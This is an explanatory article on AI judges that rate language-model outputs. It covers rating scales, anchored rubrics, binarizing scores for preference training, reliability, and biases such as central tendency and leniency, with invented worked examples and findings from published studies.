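# AI-generated ratings: how well they measure, and what is lost by making them binary

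## How AI judges give ratings and what binarizing means

An AI judge is a language model used to evaluate text, usually another language model's answers. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. The practice grew because the alternatives had drawbacks. In the survey *LLMs-as-Judges*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out that older automatic metrics often miss fluency, coherence and creativity in open-ended writing, while human annotation takes a lot of time and money.

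AI judges commonly give ratings on a short numeric scale, such as 1 to 5. People often binarize these ratings, which means reducing them to two categories (pass and fail, or preferred and rejected), before using them to train a model, choose data or rank systems. Binarizing simplifies the data but discards some of the information in the rating. Whether that loss matters depends on what the original number measured and how the two categories are used.

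### What a judge receives and returns

A judge receives a prompt, one or more responses, and a rubric (the written evaluation criteria). Some set-ups add a reference answer, which helps with factual questions the judge may not be able to answer itself. The judge then returns a score or a verdict, usually with an explanation and sometimes with advice on improving the response.

In pointwise judging, the judge sees one response and gives it a score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical template, which asks the judge to reason step by step and then give a single integer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. It doesn't explain what separates a 6 from a 7. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a project on generating preference data, defines scores more explicitly in its prompt for instruction following: a 1 means an irrelevant answer, a 3 means partial compliance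 (for example, meeting the goal but not the restrictions, or the reverse), a 4 means minor deviations, and a 5 means that the response meets every requirement. Such descriptions are called anchors.

In pairwise judging, the judge sees two responses and says which is better. A template in *Omni-Reward* (2025) lets the judge choose A, B, or a third option for responses that are equal or too close to call. The template also includes an instruction to avoid ties and be as decisive as possible, so if data from such a prompt contains few ties, the prompt is part of the reason. The order of the two responses can also affect the verdict, so Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. They also tested a hybrid in which the judge reads both responses together but scores each one separately.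 In listwise judging, the judge ranks a whole set of responses at once.

Preferences computed by checking which of two ratings is higher are different data from preferences that a judge gives directly, even when the judge and responses are the same. Li and colleagues warn against treating these formats as interchangeable. A judge may rate one response 5 and another 4, yet not consistently prefer the first when it compares them side by side. Pairwise verdicts are also not always transitive: a judge can prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C.

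### Where the scores go

One use of AI ratings is to evaluate how good a system is. MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations, had GPT-4 rate each reply from 1 to 10 and reported the mean. AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 questions, reported how often a model's answer beat a baseline's. Unlike MT-Bench, AlpacaEval therefore counts a slightly better answer the same as a far better one.

Developers also use scores to select data. In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers to a prompt, and the highest-scoring one is shown to the user or used as a training example. According to its report *Llama 2* (2023), Meta used the second method for its Llama 2 chat models. It sampled several answers per prompt and trained the model further on the best one. The scores came from a reward model, which is trained to give each response a number that later training is meant to raise.

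Reward models learn from ratings or preferences, many of which now come from AI judges. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) is an influential early example. The dataset contains 63,967 instructions, each answered by four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. GPT-4 rated all 255,864 answers from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It rated the four answers to an instruction together to limit inconsistency between runs. One version of the resulting reward model was trained on this data alone, using the average of the four aspect scores.

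Whether a judge compares two answers or scores one at a time tends to depend on how the ratings will be used. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of judges that grade mathematical work, describes pairwise comparison as central to collecting preferences, and pointwise scoring as important for tasks that need a calibrated absolute judgment, such as reward modeling, rubric-based grading or feedback to students.

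### What kind of number a rating is

In 1946 the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens proposed a classification of measurements that is still in common use. Three of its four levels matter here. A nominal measurement names a category, such as the language of a response. An ordinal measurement ranks the categories, but the distances between them may be unequal. An interval measurement has equal steps, as with degrees Celsius. A judge's 1-to-5 rating can safely be treated as ordinal, because 5 is better than 4 and 4 is better than 3, but the prompt doesn't ensure that those two steps are the same size. Averaging ratings, as MT-Bench and UltraFeedback both do, treats them as interval data.

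Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, usually treats an ordered score as reflecting a continuous quantity that can't be observed directly. Here that quantity is the quality of the response as the rater, an AI judge or a person, perceives it. Thresholds divide this continuum into categories, and the score depends on which category the response falls into. *Likert Scales* (Ferrando, Morales-Vives and colleagues, 2025), a guide to designing such scales, describes the ideal thresholds as roughly symmetrical and evenly spaced, so that scores rise almost in a straight line with the underlying quantity. In the worst case, most of the thresholds are clustered at one end. Scores still rise with quality, but a one-point increase can then mean a small improvement in one part of the scale and a much larger one in another.

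As an invented example, suppose a judge's four thresholds lie at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and four responses to one prompt, A, B, C and D, have latent qualities of 1.6, 1.4, 0.6 and −0.8. The judge rates them 5, 4, 4 and 2. A and B get different scores although they are only 0.2 apart, because a threshold lies between them, while B and C get the same score although they are 0.8 apart. Rating the responses therefore loses some information even before the ratings are binarized, and even with evenly spaced thresholds and no error. In practice the thresholds are unknown, though statistical models can estimate them from enough ratings.

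Machine-learning papers often loosely call a 1-to-5 score a "Likert rating", after the psychologist Rensis Likert, who introduced his scale in 1932. Likert's scale was the sum of a respondent's scores on several statements about the same attitude, and Ferrando and colleagues insist that a single item is not a Likert scale. The difference matters because the quirks of individual items partly cancel in a sum, and a total over many items can take far more than five values. A judge's rating is usually one item, so nothing offsets that item's quirks. Averaging UltraFeedback's four aspects seems closer to Likert's method, but honesty and helpfulness are different qualities, and a response can be honest without being helpful.

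### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the things rated. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) interprets a reliability of 0.7 to mean that 70% of the variance comes from true differences in quality and 30% from measurement error. Values above 0.7 are acceptable by psychometric convention.

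Since reliability is a share, it depends on the responses as well as the judge. If a judge's errors have a variance of 0.3 and the true qualities of the responses have a variance of 0.7, reliability is 0.7. If the same judge rates a batch of near-identical responses, with a variance of 0.1, reliability drops to 0.25, although the judge is as accurate as before. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports a case where a common reliability coefficient for pass/fail verdicts was 0.52. A scorer that made no errors would have received the same value on those responses, even though 0.52 seems to indicate a mediocre judge.

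When several raters score the same items, the usual coefficient is the intraclass correlation (ICC). *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) describes it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. The absolute-agreement form of the ICC, unlike the consistency form, counts it as error when one rater is consistently stricter than another.

Validity is the degree to which scores reflect the quality they are meant to measure. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of guiding questions for people who use judges, calls a measurement valid when its scores can be meaningfully interpreted in terms of the concept being measured. A judge that always rewards the longer answer is reliable but not valid, like a bathroom scale that always shows five kilos too many.

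*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested separately whether seven judges in four domains kept their verdicts when a small edit left the relevant meaning of a text alone, and whether they changed them when an edit altered that meaning. Human annotators, without any model, determined which direction the verdict should take. At settings where the judges scored 0.945 out of 1 for steadiness under harmless edits, they scored only 0.319 for responding to meaningful ones. Their verdicts tended to respond when an edit made a claim broader, but not when it made the claim firmer. Several judges can miss the same kind of change, so strong agreement among them is weak evidence that they are right.

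### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry formula

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. Its training data, however, often consists of pairs with a winner and a loser, and something has to connect the two. The usual connection is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

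$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the two responses, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of winning. A difference of 1 gives the response with the higher reward a chance of about 73%, and a difference of 3 about 95%. Adding ten points to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a reward doesn't measure how good a response is in itself.

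Training uses the formula in reverse, adjusting the reward model's scores to fit the recorded choices. The penalty for each pair is −log σ(r of the winner − r of the loser), which shrinks as the winner's score rises further above the loser's. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that the same formula is also the basis of direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model.

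The penalty does not depend on how much better the winner was. In principle, the reward model can still learn the size of a lead from how often each response wins. If 73 of 100 people choose A over B, their rewards should end up about 1 apart. But when one judge compares each pair only once, there are no such frequencies, and the reward model has to infer the size of each lead from patterns across other prompts and responses.

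### Three operations with one name

Papers use "binarize" for at least three operations: using a cutoff to turn a single rating into one of two labels, keeping only the sign of the difference between two ratings, and discarding how strong a rater said a preference was. These operations take different inputs and lose different information. The four responses above, rated 5, 4, 4 and 2, make the first two operations easy to compare.

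| Pair | Ratings | Cutoff at 4 | Sign of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5, 4 | both pass | A preferred |
| A and C | 5, 4 | both pass | A preferred |
| A and D | 5, 2 | A passes, D fails | A preferred |
| B and C | 4, 4 | both pass | tie |
| B and D | 4, 2 | B passes, D fails | B preferred |
| C and D | 4, 2 | C passes, D fails | C preferred |

A cutoff at 4 gives three passes and one fail. The best response, A, is now indistinguishable from B and C, and only three of the six pairs still have an order. The binary ratings show only whether each response was good enough, and that depends on how strict the judge is. A judge who is one point stricter would give 4, 3, 3 and 1, and the same cutoff would then pass only A. A user who keeps the original ratings can move the cutoff later. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* similarly asked every judge for a graded verdict and then applied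 the cutoff itself, which let it compare all seven judges on the same terms.

The sign rule, which records only which rating is higher, gives five ordered pairs and one tie. The stricter judge's ratings of 4, 3, 3 and 1 produce exactly the same preferences, so the rule can't distinguish four excellent responses from four bad ones in the same order. It also discards the margin, the size of the difference between two scores, so 5 against 4 gets the same label as 5 against 2. A loss that requires a winner can't use ties, which can be very common. In the data behind *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), coarse scores left about 67% of pairs tied.

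The chat model Zephyr is a well-known use of the sign rule. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, took the UltraFeedback ratings, labelled the response with the highest mean score "chosen", and picked one of the other three at random as "rejected". They picked at random, rather than taking the lowest-scoring response, because they wanted more variety and a harder training task. In the example, this procedure always chooses A, and two times out of three it rejects a response that the judge rated 4. B can therefore be rejected here with the same rating that passes it under the cutoff.

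The margin between two responses can affect the outcome of training even when the label ignores it. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open language model, describes an attempt to update judge-based preference data by using better models to write the responses. The new data initially brought no improvement over the old, but results improved significantly once the developers considered the gap in quality between chosen and rejected responses. They compared whole data pipelines, so the result does not isolate the effect of the margin, but it suggests that pairs with identical labels are not equally useful.

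Dropping the strength starts from a different kind of rating, in which the rater compares two responses directly and says how much better one is. Meta's human annotators for *Llama 2* chose the better of two responses and marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. The basic training loss uses only which response was chosen and which was rejected, so it treats all four grades the same. Meta then added a term that restores the strength. In the running example, a judge might call A slightly better than B and significantly better than D, and both verdicts would become "A preferred".

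The grades gave some indication of how far to trust each preference. On Meta's own safety test set, its safety reward model agreed with the annotators on 94.3% of the "significantly better" pairs but on only 55.3% of the "negligibly better" ones, which is close to chance. Annotators also agreed with each other more on the clearer pairs. In a dataset that drops the grades, near-guesses and obvious cases look equally certain.

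More detail is not always better. *When Less Is More* (2025), a statistical study of paired comparisons, shows that reducing answers such as "strongly agree" and "somewhat disagree" to a binary choice can significantly improve the estimate of the true ranking, even though it loses significant information about the strength of each preference. This result does not help someone who wants to know how much better A is than D, because a ranking gives only the order.

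## Choosing the scale and describing its points

If a prompt only asks a judge to rate a response from 1 to 5, the prompt fixes the number of categories, but the judge has to set the thresholds between them, such as how good a response must be to get a 4. The obvious way to influence those thresholds is to add anchors, which describe what each point means. The range of the numbers, the labels on the points and the order in which the prompt lists them also affect the scores, usually without anyone intending it.

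### How anchors work

The simplest scale has only numbers, with no descriptions of its points. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used one in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* to have judges rate how similar two sentences are. Their prompt lists factors to consider, such as shared vocabulary, and gives the range for the rating, but it doesn't describe how a 2 differs from a 3.

Labels for the ends of a scale help if they are informative. The same researchers' prompt for summaries labels 0 "lowest" and 5 "highest", which a judge would have assumed anyway. Labels such as "contradicts the source" and "fully supported by the source" would give the rater something to check at each end, although the rater would still have to decide how to divide up the middle.

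Some rubrics give some criteria more anchors than others. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) reproduces a 100-point Korean writing rubric. Several of its criteria have three anchors, but the criterion for creative content, worth 10 of the 40 content points, has anchors only at 0 and 10. The total adds points from all these criteria as if they were in the same unit.

Describing every point on a scale can set each threshold, but only if the descriptions are specific. Li, Zhao and colleagues divided their scale for MT-Bench into five bands, from "Poor" through "Average" to "Excellent". The judge still has to decide what an average answer looks like, which is hardly easier than deciding what a 3 looks like. *ActiveUltraFeedback* uses more specific descriptions, in which a 3 can mean that an answer meets the goal but not the restrictions.

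In 1963 the psychologists Patricia Smith and Lorne Kendall published *Retranslation of Expectations*, which described a method for writing and checking such descriptions. Scales made this way are now called behaviorally anchored scales. Smith and Kendall worked with head nurses, who named the qualities that mattered in a nurse and wrote examples of behavior showing a high, acceptable or low level of each. Other nurses then received the examples without the headings and decided which quality each one illustrated. Smith and Kendall dropped the examples that were not reliably matched to the original quality. Raters placed the remaining examples on a scale, and Smith and Kendall dropped those on which the raters disagreed widely. Each example that was left became an anchor at its average position. A prompt writer who drafts five descriptions alone doesn't test whether other people would match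 them to the intended quality or agree on where they belong on the scale.

A scored example is a complete response shown to the rater with the score it deserves. Examples can convey distinctions that are hard to put into words, but they may also influence a judge in ways the prompt writer didn't intend. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge that scored a financial advice assistant. When one example of a 4-point answer was added to the judge's prompt, the scores of other, unrelated answers shifted.

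### A weak and a well-anchored rubric

The two invented rubrics below are for rating faithfulness, meaning whether a summary makes only claims that its source supports. With the well-anchored version, the judge starts at 1 and gives the first score whose description fits.

| Score | Weak | Well-anchored |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very poor | The main point contradicts the source or has no basis in it. |
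| 2 | Poor | The main point has a basis in the source, but two or more other claims contradict the source or have no basis in it. |
| 3 | Average | The main point has a basis in the source, but one other claim contradicts the source or has no basis in it. |
| 4 | Good | Every claim has a basis in the source, but at least one is stronger, broader or more precise than the source allows. |
| 5 | Excellent | Every claim matches the source in substance, scope and strength. |

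If two judges give a summary 2 and 4 under the weak rubric, it is unclear whether they noticed different errors or one judge is stricter. Under the well-anchored rubric, each score reflects the judge's view of particular claims.

A scored example can settle some of the hard cases that remain. Suppose the source reports that a drug reduced headaches in adults, and the summary says that it reduces headaches at all ages. One judge might treat this as a claim with no basis (a 3) and another as an overstatement (a 4). Putting this summary in the prompt with a score of 4 makes it clear that such a claim counts as an overstatement.

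The well-anchored scale is still ordinal, so its steps need not be equal. One more false claim separates a 3 from a 2, while a slight exaggeration separates a 5 from a 4. Counting errors also puts long summaries at a disadvantage, because they contain more claims that could be wrong. Precise anchors can therefore lead judges to consistently measure something slightly different from what the user cares about.

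### Whether fuller anchors improve judges

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models rate about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 others for toxicity, then compared the results with average ratings from 10 to 15 people. The shortest prompt contained little more than the task and the scale. The longest also described the points of the scale and added scoring principles, a step-by-step procedure and examples. For toxicity, agreement with people rose from 0.910 to 0.941 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For sentiment, it stayed at about 0.96 with every prompt.

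Much of the improvement on toxicity came from the −3 to 3 scale. On that scale, judges rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average (after conversion to a 1–7 scale), probably because they took zero to mean "neutral" rather than the midpoint between harmless and extremely toxic. Longer prompts reduced this error. This is a good reason to describe the points of an unusual scale, but weaker evidence that descriptions would help as much on an ordinary one.

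In a separate task, the same judges decided whether answers to difficult questions were correct, with the right answer provided. Detailed prompts barely changed their accuracy, but the share of their errors that came from accepting a wrong answer fell from 81.3% to 52.4%. The detailed prompts seem to have raised the judges' threshold for accepting an answer without making them much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

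Scored examples have helped in essay grading. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges three scored essays (one high, one medium and one low) and some extra context. GPT-4o's agreement with human graders rose on every criterion. For word choice in one set of essays, its Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two raters rank things, rose from 0.452 to 0.554. On the same criterion, Llama 3.1 70B's tau fell from 0.547 to 0.507.

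More examples were not reliably better either. Some of the original rubrics came with 10 to 18 scored essays, and cutting these to three lowered GPT-4o's agreement with people on two essay tasks and raised it on a third. When the judges rated how well chatbot answers followed instructions, three examples raised agreement for both models, but not by a statistically significant amount. The example essays answered the same question as the essays being scored, an advantage that a general-purpose judge seldom has.

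Clearer wording can also make judges agree more with each other without making them agree more with people. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, identified the rubric clauses on which five judges disagreed most and had one of those judges, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite them, adding examples to about half. On SummEval, a benchmark of news summaries with expert ratings, alpha among the judges rose by 0.069 (95% interval 0.046 to 0.092). Agreement with the experts did not detectably change (tau changed by −0.007, interval −0.037 to 0.021). Claude was given no human ratings, so nothing steered its rewrites towards the experts' reading of the criteria. On medical conversations and chat dialogue, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

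In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organization RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) advise against overly complex prompting unless evidence from the domain supports it. Full anchors seem worth writing for subjective criteria such as toxicity, but only a comparison with some human ratings will show whether they improved the judge's ratings.

### How many points

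For decades, psychologists have studied how the number of points on a scale affects people's ratings. In 2000 Carolyn Preston and Andrew Colman had 149 people rate a shop or restaurant they had recently visited, on scales with 2 to 11 points and on a 101-point scale. Scales with two, three or four points did relatively badly on several measures of reliability, validity and ability to discriminate. Results improved up to about seven points, and answers tended to become less repeatable with more than ten. In a 2008 simulation, Luis Lozano, Eduardo García-Cueto and José Muñiz put the best number between four and seven, with little gain beyond that.

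Rescaling doesn't always make ratings from different scales fully comparable. In 2008, John Dawes found that 5-point and 7-point scales gave the same average once he rescaled them, but a 10-point scale gave a slightly lower one.

These results may not carry over to language models, which don't get tired or lose track of eleven options the way a person might. There is little direct evidence because, as *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) points out, researchers rarely test the effect of the scale's structure on its own. The available comparisons have conflicting results.

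In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that write research reports, AI judges agreed with people more when they used two categories than when they used three. Macro F1, which averages an accuracy-like score over the categories, was 0.72 to 0.76 when each criterion was simply met or not met, and 0.53 to 0.57 when a third category gave partial credit. Some of that gap is expected, because random guessing would score about 0.5 with two equally common categories and 0.33 with three. Higher agreement on two categories also doesn't show that the third carried no information.

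By contrast, *RPC-Bench* (2026), which tests understanding of research papers, found that scores with decimals matched human assessments better than whole numbers did. The whole numbers clustered so much that they missed small differences in quality. Similarly, Vaugrante and Hagendorff found an average error of 0.44 points on their finer scales (0–1 with decimals, and 0–100) and 0.55 on their coarser ones. However, their coarser group included the troublesome −3 to 3 scale, and since the human scores were averages with fractions, a judge restricted to whole numbers could not have matched them exactly. Judges also tend to use just a few levels of a 0–100 scale, which limits the benefit of the extra points.

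### Comparing 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100

Li, Zhao and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of numeric ranges. They drew 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. Twelve graduate students rated every item on a 0–5, a 0–10 and a 0–100 scale, with at least a week between sessions on the same benchmark. Six AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral 7B) rated the same items on the same scales. Both the students and the models could give fractional scores on every scale. The researchers then compared the average human score for each item with the average judge score, using the absolute-agreement ICC.

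The table gives the agreement between people and judges on each scale. The last two columns show how reliable each panel's average was on the 0–5 scale.

| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 | People's panel | Judges' panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 | 0.957 | 0.944 |
| STS-B (sentence similarity) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 | 0.978 | 0.969 |
| ToxiGen (toxicity) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 | 0.953 | 0.963 |
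| MoralChoice (moral decisions) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 | 0.949 | 0.957 |
| SummEval (summaries) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 | 0.930 | 0.573 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 | 0.881 | 0.820 |
| MT-Bench (conversation) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 | 0.899 | 0.632 |

The 0–5 scale did best overall and on four of the six benchmarks. MT-Bench favored 0–10 and STS-B favored 0–100.

The paper gives no confidence intervals for these figures. A rough calculation for 150 independent items gives 95% intervals of about 0.80 to 0.89 for the 0–5 scale and 0.74 to 0.85 for the 0–10 scale. These intervals overlap, but the same raters scored the same items on both scales, so the difference is more certain than the overlap suggests, and the gap of 0.048 could be real. The gap of 0.013 between 0–5 and 0–100 is too small to justify preferring either scale. Each benchmark has only 25 items, so the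 interval for MT-Bench on the 0–10 scale is wide, roughly 0.24 to 0.78, and includes its results on the other two scales.

The weak result for 0–10 may also be due more to the people than to the judges. Reliability among the six men fell from 0.904 on 0–5 to 0.836 on 0–10, while it hardly changed among the six women and rose slightly among the judges. Another group of twelve students might not show the same drop.

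The researchers repeated the comparison for two judges at four temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's output is). The 0–5 scale came first or tied for first in six of the eight comparisons. But Gemini's agreement with people on the 0–100 scale varied from 0.704 to 0.784 across temperatures, which is more than the gap between the best and worst scales in the main result.

Reliability varies much more between benchmarks than between scales. On SummEval, it was 0.573 for the panel of six AI judges and 0.930 for the panel of twelve people. A larger panel averages out more error, but the standard correction for panel size still gives six people about 0.87. The judges' pooled reliability of 0.944 hides their low reliability on SummEval, because reliability is higher when the items are more varied.

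The study allowed fractional scores. With one decimal place, a 0–5 scale has 51 possible scores and a 0–10 scale has 101. The experiment therefore tests the range of the numbers rather than the number of categories, so it doesn't directly support the common practice of prompting for a whole number from 1 to 5.

### Order, labels and direction

Small changes to the prompt alter many scores, even when the criteria and the five descriptions stay the same. Li, Dou and colleagues changed one feature at a time in a standard prompt that listed the descriptions from 1 to 5. They reversed or shuffled the list, replaced the numbers with letters (E for 1 up to A for 5) or Roman numerals, or added a reference answer with a stated score. The table shows the percentage of 2,780 responses whose score changed.

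| Judge | Reversed order | Random order | Letters | Roman numerals | Reference scored 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6 | 22.6 | 18.2 | 16.5 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2 | 30.9 | 19.9 | 19.5 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 28.9 | 37.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31.0 | 28.0 | 25.4 | 21.8 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2 | 34.9 | 30.5 | 33.0 | 36.5 |

Most changes in order or labels moved a score by one point, and they didn't consistently make the judges worse. Reversing the order raised GPT-4o's correlation with human scores on these responses from 0.567 to 0.584. Roman numerals also helped it slightly but hurt both Qwen models. The researchers recommend trying unconventional formats, but the gains are small, and a format that helps one model may hurt another.

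Reference answers had a stronger effect. When the reference came with a score between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen models tended to give the response a similar score. A reference scored 5 did not have this effect, and it produced some of the best correlations with human ratings. The researchers generated a new answer to fit each lower score, so the reference's wording changed along with its score. Their standard prompt had no reference, so the last column combines the effect of seeing a good answer with the effect of the "5" attached to it.

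Some of the changes in the table may be inconsistency, since a judge can score the same response differently under an identical prompt. To account for this, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, ran the ordinary prompt twice. They also ran a version that reversed the numbers, so that 1 meant excellent, without changing the descriptions. On SummEval, GPT-4o mini repeated its own score 90.1% of the time under the ordinary prompt. After the reversal, only 65.2% of its scores matched when converted back to the original scale. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86.2% and 81.9%. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, the reversal lowered agreement by more than two percentage points in 30 of 35 cases.

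On SummEval, reversing the scale affected six of the seven judges least when they rated consistency with the source, and most when they rated coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that judges rely less on the number when they can check a criterion against a text, with some exceptions, such as safety. If this is right, anchors that refer to checkable features should reduce the effect somewhat. Averaging the ordinary and reversed scores raised agreement with people in 13 of 14 comparisons, usually by 0.02 or less on Kendall's tau, but it requires a second rating. Averaging also reduces random error, so the reversal may not account for all of the improvement.

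The direction of a scale matters most when a high score means something bad. *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, an essay by Padolsey for the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, reports that judges rating the sexism of the same item gave it an average of 1.68 on a 1–5 scale and 3.17 on an A–E scale, where A meant high sexism. Padolsey suggests that models learn from things like star ratings that higher is better, which makes them less likely to give high numbers to bad content.

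The essay doesn't state which numbers the letters stood for. If A counted as 5, the two averages are directly comparable. If A counted as 1, 3.17 corresponds to 2.83 on a scale where 5 is the most sexist. Either way, the letter scale produced the harsher rating, and a moderator who flags everything above 2.5 would flag the item on the letter scale and clear it on the numeric one. The comparison can't show whether the letters caused the difference, because the letter scale also put the most severe category first.

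## Central tendency, leniency and repeated scores

A judge can distort scores in consistent ways even when the prompt stays the same. Central tendency means avoiding the ends of the scale, so that bad responses score too high and good ones too low. Leniency means scoring everything higher than it deserves. Some judges also give certain numbers far more often than the responses justify. Range restriction can look similar, but it occurs when the responses are all of similar quality, so that even an accurate judge uses only part of the scale.

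In this invented example, five responses deserve the scores 1 to 5, and three judges with different habits rate them.

| Response | Deserved score | Central tendency | Leniency | Favorite number (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Q | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| R | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| S | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| T | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The lenient judge adds a point to every score but can't go above 5, so S and T both get 5. The judge that overuses 4 scores Q and R too high and T too low. Averages are a poor guide to these errors. The judge with central tendency averages 3, which is the correct average, while the judge that overuses 4 averages 3.4 and looks slightly lenient.

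### Telling the patterns apart

The judge's scores alone can't reveal which pattern is present, because different combinations of responses and habits can produce the same scores.

| Deserved scores | Judge | Scores given |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Central tendency | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 |
| 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 | Accurate | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Lenient | 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 | Accurate | 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 |
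| 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 | Central tendency | 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 |
| 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 | Lenient | 2, 2, 2, 3, 4 |

The last two rows show that central tendency can look like leniency when most of the responses are bad, because nearly all of the judge's errors are then scores that are too high. If most of the responses were excellent, the same tendency would look like severity.

Distinguishing leniency, central tendency and a habit of giving a particular number requires outside evidence of what the responses deserve, such as human ratings. A lenient judge's average rating is too high at every level of quality where the scale leaves room for a higher one. A judge with central tendency rates poor responses too high and good ones too low, on average. Changing the scale helps to identify a number habit. When the scale changes from 1–5 to 0–10, a judge that gives middle ratings should move from 3 to 5, while one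 that habitually gives 4 may keep doing so. Reversing the scale, as Kim and colleagues did, is another check. When 1 means excellent, leniency should produce more 1s and 2s, but a habit of giving 4 would make the ratings harsher.

Errors in human ratings can make an accurate judge look as if it has central tendency. Some of the responses that a person scored 5 deserved a 4, so an accurate judge's average for that group will be below 5. Averaging several people's ratings reduces this problem.

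### What rounding makes permanent

If a judge compresses its scores evenly and reports them with decimals, a user who knows the amount of compression can undo it. Suppose every score is only 40% as far from 3 as it should be. Dividing each score's distance from 3 by 0.4 restores the original distance. If the compressed scores are rounded to whole numbers, the user can no longer recover the original values.

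| Response | Quality | Rounded without compression | Compressed | Compressed, then rounded | Stretched back after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.2 | 1 | 2.28 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Q | 2.1 | 2 | 2.64 | 3 | 3 |
| R | 3.0 | 3 | 3.00 | 3 | 3 |
| S | 3.9 | 4 | 3.36 | 3 | 3 |
| T | 4.8 | 5 | 3.72 | 4 | 5.5 |

Without compression, all five responses would still have different scores after rounding. After compression, every response with a quality between 1.75 and 4.25 gets a 3. Q, R and S therefore have the same score, and no later calculation, including stretching the scale, can separate them using these scores alone.

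A researcher who checked only the correlation would miss the compression, because the compressed scores correlate perfectly with quality before rounding. Stretching the scores also magnifies any random error that the judge added after compressing, so an error of 0.1 becomes 0.25 in this example.

A judge that writes a single whole number doesn't report fractional values such as the 2.64 and 3.36 in the table. The probabilities it assigned to each possible score may preserve some of that detail, if the user can get them.

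### Judges that avoid both ends

*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) found central tendency in AI judges that scored a clock-drawing test for cognitive impairment. The patient draws a clock showing a given time, and a rater scores the drawing from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The researchers chose 597 drawings by older Americans, with about 100 at each score, so range restriction can't explain a shortage of extreme ratings. The judges were GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, and their prompt described all six scores.

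GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that people had scored 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that people had scored 5. Overall, 92% of its scores were within one point of the human score, about the same as the 91% for the best image model that the researchers had trained for the task. Counting one-point errors as correct therefore hid GPT-5's tendency to avoid the ends of the scale.

Errors at the ends of a scale can only go inward, so any imperfect rater will show some of this pattern. The trained image model is a useful comparison because its scores had the same limits and were compared with the same human labels. Its scores were wrong in the direction of the middle 25.6% of the time, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5. GPT-5 seems to have had some central tendency beyond the effect of the scale's limits, but much less than its errors at the two ends suggest.

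GPT-5 also gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings that people had scored 4, and to only 22 of those they had scored 5. This suggests that it could barely tell the two groups apart, in which case correcting its use of the scale wouldn't help much with the top scores. Zhang and colleagues instead take the result as evidence that the model can use the top score but tends to avoid it. However, a judge that only had a high threshold for a 5 would still give more 5s to the better drawings.

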